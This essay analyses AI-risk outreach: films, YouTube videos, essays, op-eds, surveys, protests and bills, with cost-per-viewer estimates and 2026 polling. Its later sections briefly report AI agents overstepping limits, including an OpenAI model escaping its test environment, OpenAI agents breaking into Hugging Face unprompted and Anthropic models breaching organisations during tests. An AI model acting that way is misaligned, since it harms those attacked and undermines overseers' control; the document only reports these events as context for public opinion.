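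Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*, and the review site Rotten Tomatoes counted 86% of 57 reviews as positive. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* found the film's balance frustrating on the surface but a fair reflection of an uncertain future. Others thought Roher had left too much out. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, wanted harder questions about who would benefit from AI, and Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* wanted more from AI critics such as the researcher Timnit Gebru. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'* quotes the Los Angeles Times, which called the film an "aggravating soup of information and opinion". Such complaints were likely because the film was meant to introduce the whole subject to newcomers.

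*The AI Doc* had a small cinema audience. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its opening weekend. Takings fell 61% the next weekend and totalled $1,271,825 after two weeks. If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people saw it. If they all stayed to the end, they watched for a combined 184,000 hours or so, less than half the total for the MechaHitler video.

Documentaries rarely do much better in cinemas. *Melania*, a film about the president's wife, opened with about $7 million, the best opening in 14 years for a documentary other than a concert film, according to Fortune (2026). Roher's film about Navalny took about $106,000 in cinemas but won an Oscar. *The AI Doc* came out for home viewing on 14 April and later reached the streaming service Peacock, where it may well have found most of its audience. Comparing its cost per hour of viewing with that of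 a YouTube video would require its budget and streaming figures.

The film's website had 6,948 newsletter sign-ups by 5 April, Slashdot reported. That is about seven for every hundred tickets at the same assumed price, although people could sign up without seeing the film, and joining a mailing list takes less effort than writing to a legislator. Some viewers found the ending hollow. One objected that Roher interviewed three chief executives without asking what they would do to prevent disaster, then placed the burden on the audience. In *The AI Doc*, the marketing writer Scott (2026) recommended the film warmly, but the idea that governments might be the answer filled him with dread because he couldn't imagine American politicians understanding the problem. His reaction fits the risk described in the theory of fear appeals, that viewers will be frightened and have no response they believe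 in.

Viewers who wanted to act also got different advice depending on where they looked. The film directs them to the Human Movement, whose website, as Scott quotes it, begins with what social media did to children and goes on to AI companies taking people's livelihoods. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose founders appear in the film, has a page called *The AI Doc* that links to the same movement and lists seven principles. These include safety testing, legal liability and international limits on AI, but don't mention extinction. MIRI published answers for viewers that predict extinction and call for a treaty. The film therefore helped introduce both the present-concern message and the plain extinction message.

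Nobody seems to have published a study of the film's audience. The closest is Kestin and Soares's survey from the same month, which concerned a talk at Harvard. Streaming would make a study of the film fairly cheap. Researchers could give a random half of a survey panel free access immediately and the other half access two months later, then survey everyone just before the second group can watch. They would also learn how many people watch the film when offered it.

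### What clips, long videos and films are good for

Measuring videos by viewer-minutes favours long ones almost by definition. Jeff Kaufman commented that he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, yet the introduction gets 200 million viewer-minutes and the hour 240 million. Michael Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes watched, arguing that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. If each viewer is worth ln(1 + minutes), the introduction scores about 110 million, nearly seven times the hour's score of about 16 million.

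Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last taken action because of a one-minute video. He thinks the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to Kaufman's 100 million. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel AI Species, said that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a long video. This is roughly consistent with paying by the minute, since a 20-minute video is 40 times as long as a 30-second clip. But among his own long videos, a 40-minute one earned about $7 per thousand views and a 10-minute one about $4, so four times the length earned less than twice as much per view. Advertisers also want sales, so a campaigner who only wants people to have heard of the risk might reasonably pay more for clips than they do.

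Matt Brooks, another commenter, doubts that people act on videos of any length. He sees clips as a way to influence what viewers see next, because the platform shows people more on subjects they have already watched. On TikTok, a clip may be the only thing a person sees about AI safety, whereas people who watch a half-hour video are often already interested. Trazzi's most popular clip partly supports this. It had 1.4 million views, about 15% of viewers watched all of it, and 11,000 (0.8%) began following him. The *AI 2027* video gained subscribers at nearly three times that rate per view, but a clip costs far less to make. Trazzi's TikTok audience is also older than people might expect, with 61% over 35.

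Clips therefore suit a campaign that wants many people to hear of the risk for the first time, or one that makes a single easy request. Long videos have room to explain why a system might resist being switched off, and several people have told Abramovitch and Trazzi that such videos or podcasts brought them into AI safety. Like the evidence for the novels, these are only anecdotes from people who joined, but nobody in the discussion mentioned a career that began with a clip.

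A feature film takes more effort than a successful YouTube video and, at least in cinemas, reaches fewer people. But newspapers review films, and a film gives heads of AI companies a reason to agree to an interview. People who never watch it may read about it, which could matter a good deal, since many of the changes around *The Day After* also appeared among people who hadn't seen that film. However, films take longer to make. Focus Features bought the rights to *The AI Doc* in October 2024 and released it 17 months later, while the AI in Context videos took 9 and 11 weeks. When an AI model escapes its test environment in July, as one of OpenAI's did in 2026, a clip can explain the same day what that has to do with extinction, and a YouTube channel can do so by the end of September, but a film might not arrive until the winter after next.

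## Websites and essays, and how to choose a channel

One person can write an essay about an escaped AI model without a studio or a grant, publish it on the evening the news breaks, and correct a mistake the next morning. But the best argument for writing is that readers can stop at a sentence they doubt and go back to check whether the conclusion follows, and that campaigners can answer a particular doubt, such as why engineers couldn't just switch a dangerous system off, by sending a link.

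Some officials also prefer reading. J.D. Vance told a podcast host that he had read *AI 2027* but hadn't listened to the host's episode with one of its authors. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* includes the exchange and complains that readers took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. So people can read a text closely and still draw a lesson its authors didn't intend.

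Written claims can also be precise enough for a critic to bet on, which is hard to do with the mood of a film. In a round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project lists a bet with Jan Kulveit, who will lose $800 if the scenario turns out to be as accurate as an earlier forecast by its lead author, and win $100 if it doesn't.

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large randomised experiments. People found political messages more believable on video, but video changed their attitudes and intentions only slightly more than text did. Outside an experiment, far more people will start a video than a long article, which is probably video's bigger advantage.

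Website visits are often very short. The 80,000 Hours website had 6.6 million visits and about 157,000 hours of reading in 2024, an average of 86 seconds per visit (80,000 Hours, 2025). That average probably combines many people who left at once with a few who read a whole article, so a campaigner who reports only visits is mostly counting people who read almost nothing.

### Four kinds of writing

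An essay takes a reader through one argument from start to finish. 80,000 Hours' long article on AI systems that seek power is an example, although the site's published reading figures cover the whole site rather than this article. An essay suits someone who has half an hour and hasn't heard the argument before. It works less well for a reader who gets stuck on an early step, because stopping to answer every objection would lose the other readers.

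A reference site gives separate answers to many questions. Robert Miles started AISafety.info, which had about 300 answers in 2023 and was building a chatbot for less common questions. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reports grants of about $46,000 and $54,000 for writing, an offer of another $75,000, and 15,000 visitors in the previous 30 days. If traffic had stayed at that level for a year, the two grants would have come to about 56 cents per visitor, counting each month's visitors separately. This is a rough estimate, because volunteers built the site and its answers stay useful for years.

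The team also said the site could do harm by convincing people that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to make safe. This is a particular danger for a reference site because visitors choose which one or two answers to read. Each answer therefore needs to make sense on its own and link to the previous step in the argument.

A campaign page, such as ControlAI's tool for emailing legislators, is built around a single request. Viewers who came to the tool from Siliconversations arrived ready to act, so little of the persuading happened on the page itself. Such a page costs little to build, and most of the expense is in getting people to visit it.

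A news article reaches a newspaper's readers and gains some of its reputation. The best cost figures come from Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They randomly assigned 3,571 people recruited online to read one of five opinion pieces or none, and ran a similar experiment on about 2,200 members of the elite, including journalists, congressional staff and policy professionals. Agreement with the author rose by about 20 percentage points among the online participants and 12 among the elite. About half of the effect on the online participants lasted a month.

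They then estimated what it costs to change a mind:

cost per mind changed = cost of the article ÷ (readers × share of readers who change their minds)

It cost between $5,000 and $25,000 to have an opinion piece ghostwritten and placed, and about $50,000 to buy an advertisement of the same size in the *New York Times*. They guessed that a piece in a major newspaper had around 400,000 readers. At best, $5,000 ÷ (400,000 × 0.20) comes to about 6 cents. On more cautious assumptions, $50,000 ÷ (200,000 × 0.10) comes to $2.50. They considered anything from 50 cents to $3 reasonable.

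The weakest number here is the readership, which depends on a guess that one in four readers of the opinion pages reads any given piece. The 20 points depend on where the researchers drew the line between agreeing and disagreeing, and a different line gives 13 points for the online participants and 6 for the elite. The articles argued for libertarian positions on subjects such as railways and taxes, and the libertarian Cato Institute, which employed two of the researchers, paid the participants. The effect could be smaller for extinction from AI, because it is a stranger idea than a flat tax, or larger, because fewer people have made up their minds about it.

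### Readers who never visit the page

Search engines are becoming a less reliable way for writers to reach readers who already have a question. Google now often puts an AI summary above its list of links, and people who get a summary tend to stop searching, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, although TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) notes that nobody knows exactly how much of the fall is due to AI.

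Small sites seem to have lost the most. DesignRush's *Publisher Traffic Falls 33% Globally as AI Overviews Reshape Search* reports that publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their search visits, while large ones lost 22%. Visits from chatbots more than tripled but were still less than 1% of the visits publishers got from other sites. These figures cover publishers in general, not sites about AI risk. A reference site could do even worse, because an AI summary is a good substitute for a short answer to a common question.

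A website's answers may reach as many people even when its visits fall. University of St Andrews' *The tipping point* (2025) points out that when a prospective student asks ChatGPT about a course and the answer comes from the university's website, the university's statistics don't record it. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot whether AI could resist being switched off may get an explanation that came from AISafety.info. But the chatbot may leave out a step or mix the explanation with material from a weaker source, and the reader also gets the case against AI companies from a product made by one of them.

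Automated visitors can also cost a site money. According to the AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID* (2026), its hosting costs jumped in December when traffic from users, and perhaps AI agents, exceeded what its servers could handle for free. An organisation that runs a reference site can no longer judge its success by visits alone. It could put the 20 most common objections to several chatbots every month and record whether the answers are correct and whether they link to the site.

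### The Existential Risk Observatory's experiments

The Existential Risk Observatory ran some of the earliest tests of how articles and videos affect beliefs about AI risk. Its *Paper Summary* describes the first, which Alexia Georgiadis published in 2023. She surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. Each of ten groups of 50 read an article or watched a video. Before and after doing so, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would cause it.

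After the article or video, between 26% and 64% of each group added AI to their list or moved it higher, averaging 40%. The average probability estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos did better than articles by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

There was no comparison group, and people who have just read that AI could cause extinction will naturally think of it when asked to list causes of extinction. The test is therefore better evidence that they paid attention than that they were convinced. One reader of the summary warned that people recruited through Prolific, as these were, are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Another objected that Georgiadis counted people who lowered their estimate as showing "no effect", which hides any backfire, although the averages include them.

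The comparison of formats is also weak because the articles and videos had different content. A CNN clip about Stephen Hawking did especially well, and one reader credited his reputation. Another replied that most of the clip was an interview with the author James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well. Video's advantage in this study could be due to one good speaker.

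In an April 2023 follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory divided 350 Americans among seven articles and videos, again with 50 people for each.

| Article or video | Added AI to the list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
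| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | not stated | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets were more effective. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. But with groups this small, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people. The two Time articles also had very different effects on people's estimates, so the outlet can't explain all the differences. If the participants were as liberal as Prolific users tend to be, a Fox News audience might well have produced the opposite ranking. An advocate should place an article in an outlet its intended readers already trust, which for many Republicans may be Fox.

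Longer articles also did better, and longer videos slightly better. This may have had little to do with length, because the researchers compared different pieces, not longer and shorter versions of the same piece. The Washington Post and Salon articles were about equally long, yet the Post article had a much smaller effect. To test length, the Observatory could randomly assign half of a group to read a full article and the other half to read a shortened version of it.

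In a pilot study by Wilson, participants read a three-minute article. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But Wilson asked them directly whether the article had changed their minds, so some may have said yes to be polite.

The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to list possible causes of extinction, without showing them anything first. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The Observatory reports that it had reached 34% after the summer of 2026, when the news was full of AI systems that had gone rogue. With 300 people per survey, chance alone is unlikely to produce a rise from 24% to 34%. Otto cautioned in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that some participants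 didn't take the questions seriously and that the percentage means little by itself.

Many people seem to be learning about the danger from events, so a growing share of the audience for a basic introduction would have heard of the risk without it. It may now be more useful to fund explanations of how an incident relates to extinction than announcements that the risk exists.

### What a watched hour is worth

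80,000 Hours, which has both a website and a successful video channel, says an hour spent watching its videos could reasonably be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading its site. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the kind of people it wants to recruit, and they probably engage less deeply. But they are also less likely to have found the organisation without the video.

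To convert the cost of a watched hour, divide it by its worth in reading hours:

| Worth of a watched hour | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cost per watched hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| 1/3 of a reading hour | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| 1/30 of a reading hour | $3.30 | $11.70 |
| 1/300 of a reading hour | $33 | $117 |

The 1.4 million hours people spent watching the first video were therefore worth either three times as much as all the reading on the site in 2024 or about 3% as much.

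The table is only useful alongside the cost of an hour of reading, which 80,000 Hours doesn't publish. A reader of its review on the Effective Altruism Forum divided its total costs by the hours people spent on its content and got $18 for 2024. But that total also covers career advice and a job board. About 6 of 80,000 Hours' 50 staff worked on the website in early 2026, according to its *Half-year update*. If the site took the same share of the 2024 budget of $10.38 million, an hour of reading cost about $8. Including all of that year's marketing, about $3 million, would raise the figure to $27.

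On these rough figures, the *AI 2027* video was better value unless an hour of reading is worth more than about 70 hours of watching, or 245 if marketing is counted. For the MechaHitler video, the thresholds are about 20 and 70. All four fall within 80,000 Hours' own range for this ratio, so we can't tell from its figures whether it should spend the next dollar on videos or articles.

The two videos differ in cost by less than a factor of four, while the range for the value of a watched hour spans a factor of a hundred. 80,000 Hours would therefore gain more by finding out what viewers do next than by cutting the cost of props. It could randomly sample new video subscribers and new newsletter readers, then ask both groups six months later whether they had applied for an AI safety job or course.

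### A way to choose

The same reasoning works for any channel. The idea is to estimate five things and divide by the cost:

value per dollar = people reached × share who would not otherwise have heard × change per person × part of the change that lasts × value of what they do next ÷ cost

The cautious version of the newspaper article cost $50,000, reached 200,000 people and changed the minds of 10% of them, at $2.50 each. If 40% of the people reached would soon have heard the same argument elsewhere, and half of the effect lasts a month, the article produces 200,000 × 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 6,000 lasting changes of mind. Each then costs about $8.30, more than three times the original figure, without considering whether any of these people will do anything.

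The formula also helps explain why 80,000 Hours' range is so wide. Suppose a viewer is 1/100 as likely as a reader to change careers, gets 1/6 as much from each hour, and is twice as likely not to have otherwise heard of the risk. A watched hour is then worth 1/100 × 1/6 × 2, or 1/300 of a reading hour. If the three numbers are instead 1/4, 1/3 and 4, it is worth 1/3 of a reading hour. Two colleagues who disagree about the result can use the formula to find which number they disagree about, then try to measure it.

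If the aim is to win votes, readers who come to dismiss the subject should also count as negative in the average change per person.

**Recruiting researchers.** What people do after watching or reading matters most here, because one good researcher may be worth more than thousands of slightly worried readers. A view of the *AI 2027* video cost about 1.8 cents, and a visit to AISafety.info about 56 cents on the estimate above. The site therefore recruits more researchers per dollar if its visitors are more than 31 times as likely as the video's viewers to take up the work. That seems quite possible, since many visitors arrive with a question, and some want to know how to help.

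Reach can be a misleading measure of success, as 80,000 Hours found. It spent $4.8 million on online advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its newsletter grew from about 171,000 subscribers at the end of 2021 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But in 2025 it concluded from an internal analysis that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Visits to its website then fell. 80,000 Hours attributed the fall mainly to this cut, although a general decline in search visits may have contributed. The fall did little damage if the lost visitors were unlikely recruits.

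In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, 59% said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved. Like the stories about novels, this figure comes only from people who joined. It also covers the podcast, books and individual advice as well as the website. For recruitment, the safest choice is probably a detailed essay with a clear next step, plus enough video to bring in people who would never search for it.

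**Informing officials.** Only a few hundred people matter for this aim, so most of a large audience is wasted. Suppose 50 of the right officials and aides read a $25,000 opinion piece. If 12% change their minds and half of those changes last, the piece has persuaded three people, at about $8,300 each. If ControlAI's three staff cost $100,000 each and took a year to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, ControlAI spent less than $3,000 on each and gained their public support as well as changing their minds.

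The ControlAI figures are guesses about time and pay, but the gap would remain even if they were fairly far off. Meetings also let an official raise an objection and get an answer. Writing is still useful afterwards, when an aide has to check what the visitor said. A two-page summary with a link to the full argument adds almost nothing to the cost of a meeting, and reaching its few readers may matter more than reaching a newspaper's 400,000.

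**Moving voters.** Each voter has very little influence on the result, so the cost per person has to be low and the effect has to last until the vote. At $8.30 each, changing 100,000 minds for a month would cost about $830,000, and 100,000 people are a tiny fraction of the American electorate. A campaign with that budget would do better to spend it in one state or a few close districts than across the country. It should also spend most of the money in the last weeks before the vote, because in the experiments on repeated messages, the effect had mostly worn off after two months even with three reminders.

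Short videos and newspapers that local voters trust suit this aim better than long essays. An article for voters can also seek agreement with one measure instead of the whole argument, which is closer to what the experiments on opinion pieces tested.

### When one channel feeds another

These comparisons treat each channel separately, but many people encounter several. *AI 2027* reached officials and critics as a long text before 80,000 Hours made a video about it. The organisation then announced the video in its newsletter, which it had built up partly through the advertisements that later disappointed it. After that, YouTube showed the video to viewers who were even more likely to click on it than the first ones. People also shared it in group chats and on social media, and about 4% of its views came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the MechaHitler video.

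From the start, the AISafety.info team planned for Miles to introduce the site to his YouTube audience and for other organisations to build its search tool into their own websites. A viewer who thinks of an objection halfway through a video could then look up the answer before giving up on the argument.

Dividing credit between channels is difficult. Suppose 100 people apply to a training programme after seeing a video and reading an essay. Without the video, only 20 would have applied, and without the essay, only 30. The video seems responsible for 80 applications and the essay for 70. If each team reports its own figure to donors, both are telling the truth, but donors who add the figures together will count 150 applicants instead of 100.

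A donor can avoid this by asking what the next dollar would add to what already exists. The donor should pay for a writer if the field has popular videos but no good page to link to, and for a video if it has 300 careful answers but few readers. To find out which is missing, a training programme could ask every applicant where they first heard of the risk and what convinced them to apply.

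## Whether attention turns into political action

Training programmes can ask applicants what persuaded them, but it is harder to find out what persuaded a legislature, because a member who votes for a law may have heard about it from constituents, lobbyists, colleagues and the news in the same week. Some campaigners think governments act on AI only when a large part of the public demands it. Others think a public that worries about AI but rarely thinks about it will have little effect on policy, and that a mass campaign could divide opinion along party lines, provoke a backlash or lead to badly drafted laws.

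### Mass pressure and quiet persuasion

Earth Day is probably the best precedent for a mass campaign. On 22 April 1970, about 20 million Americans joined rallies and teach-ins about pollution. By the end of the year, President Richard Nixon had created the Environmental Protection Agency and signed a strict Clean Air Act, which the Senate had passed unanimously. Nixon expected to run for re-election against Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's main author, and didn't want to look weaker on pollution. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed research on many issues and concluded that public opinion substantially affects policy, and affects it more when the issue is salient.

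People who prefer to work directly with officials can cite the Nunn–Lugar programme. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar asked Congress to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. Voters had not asked for this, and in a recession many resented sending money abroad. The senators won over colleagues in private briefings with arms experts, and the Senate passed the measure 86 to 8. The programme eventually deactivated more than 7,600 warheads.

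*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) gives this side its best statistical support. Gilens and Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with what different groups wanted. Once they had accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, those of average citizens made almost no difference to what the government did. Critics replied that rich and average Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway.

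Public anger can also produce hasty laws. After heavy newspaper coverage of dog attacks in Britain in 1991, the House of Commons passed the Dangerous Dogs Act in a single day. It banned particular breeds, and animal charities have complained ever since that it does too little about irresponsible owners. Muskie's committee, by contrast, had worked on air pollution for years before the Earth Day demonstrations. Campaigners who want a good law on AI may need both a public that cares enough to frighten politicians and a careful draft prepared in advance.

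### American opinion in the autumn of 2026

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random instead of letting them sign up. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk, but someone could be somewhat concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely.

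Questions that pollsters have repeated over the years show less alarm. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that only younger adults kept growing more worried after 2023.

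Answers to two other repeated questions, on whether AI does more harm than good, did change. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share who say it does more harm rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that the share who expected more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew's question may hide some of this change because it lets people say they are equally excited and concerned, and 37% did.

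AI matters much less to voters than the economy does. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in November's congressional elections, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. In an October poll cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote and 85% named the economy. Both polls probably overstate AI's importance to voters because they asked about it by name. A nurse who would answer an open question by talking about rent and hospital staffing might well tick AI on a list.

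Most Americans support regulating AI. EconoTimes reports that in September, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But a senator risks little by ignoring these people as long as they vote on the cost of living. If Burstein is right about salience, getting the 86% to care more would achieve more than persuading the remaining 14%.

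Data centres may be an exception. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters dislike leaders for supporting a data centre nearby, while only 8% like them for it. Neighbours can attend the planning hearing for a data centre, and residents of one Pennsylvania town stopped theirs from being built. This gives politicians a reason to oppose particular data centres, but much less reason to deal with existential risk, since a company that loses one site can train the same model at another.

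### What the campaigns have achieved

ControlAI's work has contributed to bills in Britain and the United States. The group asks supporters to write to their representatives, and asks representatives to ban superintelligence but not other AI. One video led to more than 2,000 emails through its tool, and more than a hundred British parliamentarians backed its earlier call for regulation. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking a worldwide agreement. According to *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a report on the Turkish news site Mynet, ControlAI wrote that bill. It also advised on a similar American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

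More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mynet thinks neither bill is likely to pass. The American one faces a Republican Congress and a president who opposes it. ControlAI has put its proposal before Parliament, which few groups of its size manage, but has not changed the law.

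Street protests have drawn attention to calls for a pause in AI development but have not produced a comparable result. PauseAI organised a London march in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a crowd whose worries ranged from extinction to art and jobs. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the marchers they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

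In San Francisco, the video maker Michaël Trazzi leads Stop the AI Race, a group that asks the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people at its July march, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) and News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) cover later protests.

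| Protest | People | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| London, summer 2025 | a few dozen | Transformer |
| London, February 2026 | about 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| The same march and assembly, whole day | 500 | Pull the Plug, an organiser |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| San Francisco, 11 July 2026 | about 400, or over 200 | Financial Express; Hindustan Times |
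| San Francisco, 17 September 2026 | about two dozen | Torrez |
| London, 21 November 2026 | hundreds | A News |

The London protests grew quickly between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the February crowd would look tiny compared with what came next. Nine months later, after an alarming summer for AI, the crowd was still in the hundreds. The September protest in San Francisco was small and took place on a Thursday morning, so it is weak evidence about the trend, but neither city has seen anything like a mass movement.

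Trazzi's demand resembles what some executives later said. In January, a few months after Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, a journalist asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so." In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Nobody has shown that the protests influenced Amodei or Altman, and by then both had more pressing reasons to worry. A researcher who joined the July march told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not be enough alone but could encourage people to contact their representatives.

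In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 800 people had signed it at publication, and the institute's own online counter later passed 100,000. That is hundreds of times more people than any of the marches attracted, but signing takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to doing more.

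Who signed the statement probably matters more than how many people did. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, mentions Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces. A nervous legislator can point to such people when someone calls the idea eccentric. The head of CeSIA thinks worried officials need this kind of help, though nobody has traced a legislator's vote or a clause in a law to the statement.

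### How much the events of 2026 did

Events in 2026 gave AI risk more publicity than any campaign could have bought. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. At the end of that month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and executives called for a slowdown within days.

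Attention to AI risk seems to have affected legislators. Mynet credits the Hugging Face incident in particular with making some of them more aware of the danger. The incident also seemed to persuade conservatives in Engagious' focus groups.

The effect on the wider public is harder to establish, because most of the repeated surveys came too early. Pew asked its question in June, Gallup in May and Quinnipiac in March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose survey Roser also includes, finished its interviews on 19 July, a day before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys cover the right months and show the ten-point rise since December 2025 in the share of Americans who name AI as a possible cause of extinction. But *The AI Doc*, a great many videos and the ordinary progress of AI over those nine months could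 also explain the rise.

Worry about jobs rose too, which suggests that Americans have been souring on AI for several reasons, not only because of the incidents. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared in September that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. That fear has little to do with a swarm of agents hacking a company. Quinnipiac had already found a nine-point rise on a similar question by March, months before the Hugging Face incident.

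Outreach can still influence how people interpret an incident. Someone who reads that AI agents hacked a company could conclude that the company needs better passwords, that criminals will soon have a new weapon, or that people are losing control of AI. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. This is closer to what the executives were asking for than to the position of Miotti, who argues that slowing down would do nothing about the extinction threat.

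Timing also matters. ControlAI had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices from both parties, and it already had a list of sympathetic British parliamentarians. When legislators began looking for a response to rogue agents, a finished proposal was available. Outreach clearly produced the text of Sobel's bill. Outreach and the incidents probably both contributed to its 70 supporters, and there is no way to separate their effects. Without better evidence, campaigners can't fairly take credit for the executives' change of tone or the rise in public worry.

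ControlAI could cheaply get better evidence by choosing at random which legislators to meet first, since it can't meet them all in the same month. If the early group signed its next letter at twice the rate of those still waiting, ControlAI could credit the meetings, because both groups would have read the same news. Pollsters could also repeat Quinnipiac's question about human survival every few months, to provide a baseline for measuring the effect of the next incident.

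### Partisan sorting

If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, a party that wins office could undo whatever the other has passed. Pew Research Center found that 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters called environment and climate policy very important to their vote. On AI, the figures were 54% and 34%, a much smaller but already noticeable gap.

The gap is also recent, and it reverses an earlier one. The Pew Research Center figures below are the shares of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

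| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

The overall figure barely changed after 2023 because the parties moved in opposite directions. Concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew finished this survey months before anyone introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, so such bills can't have started the trend. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is a more likely cause, since many voters base their view of an unfamiliar subject on whether they like the president who supports it.

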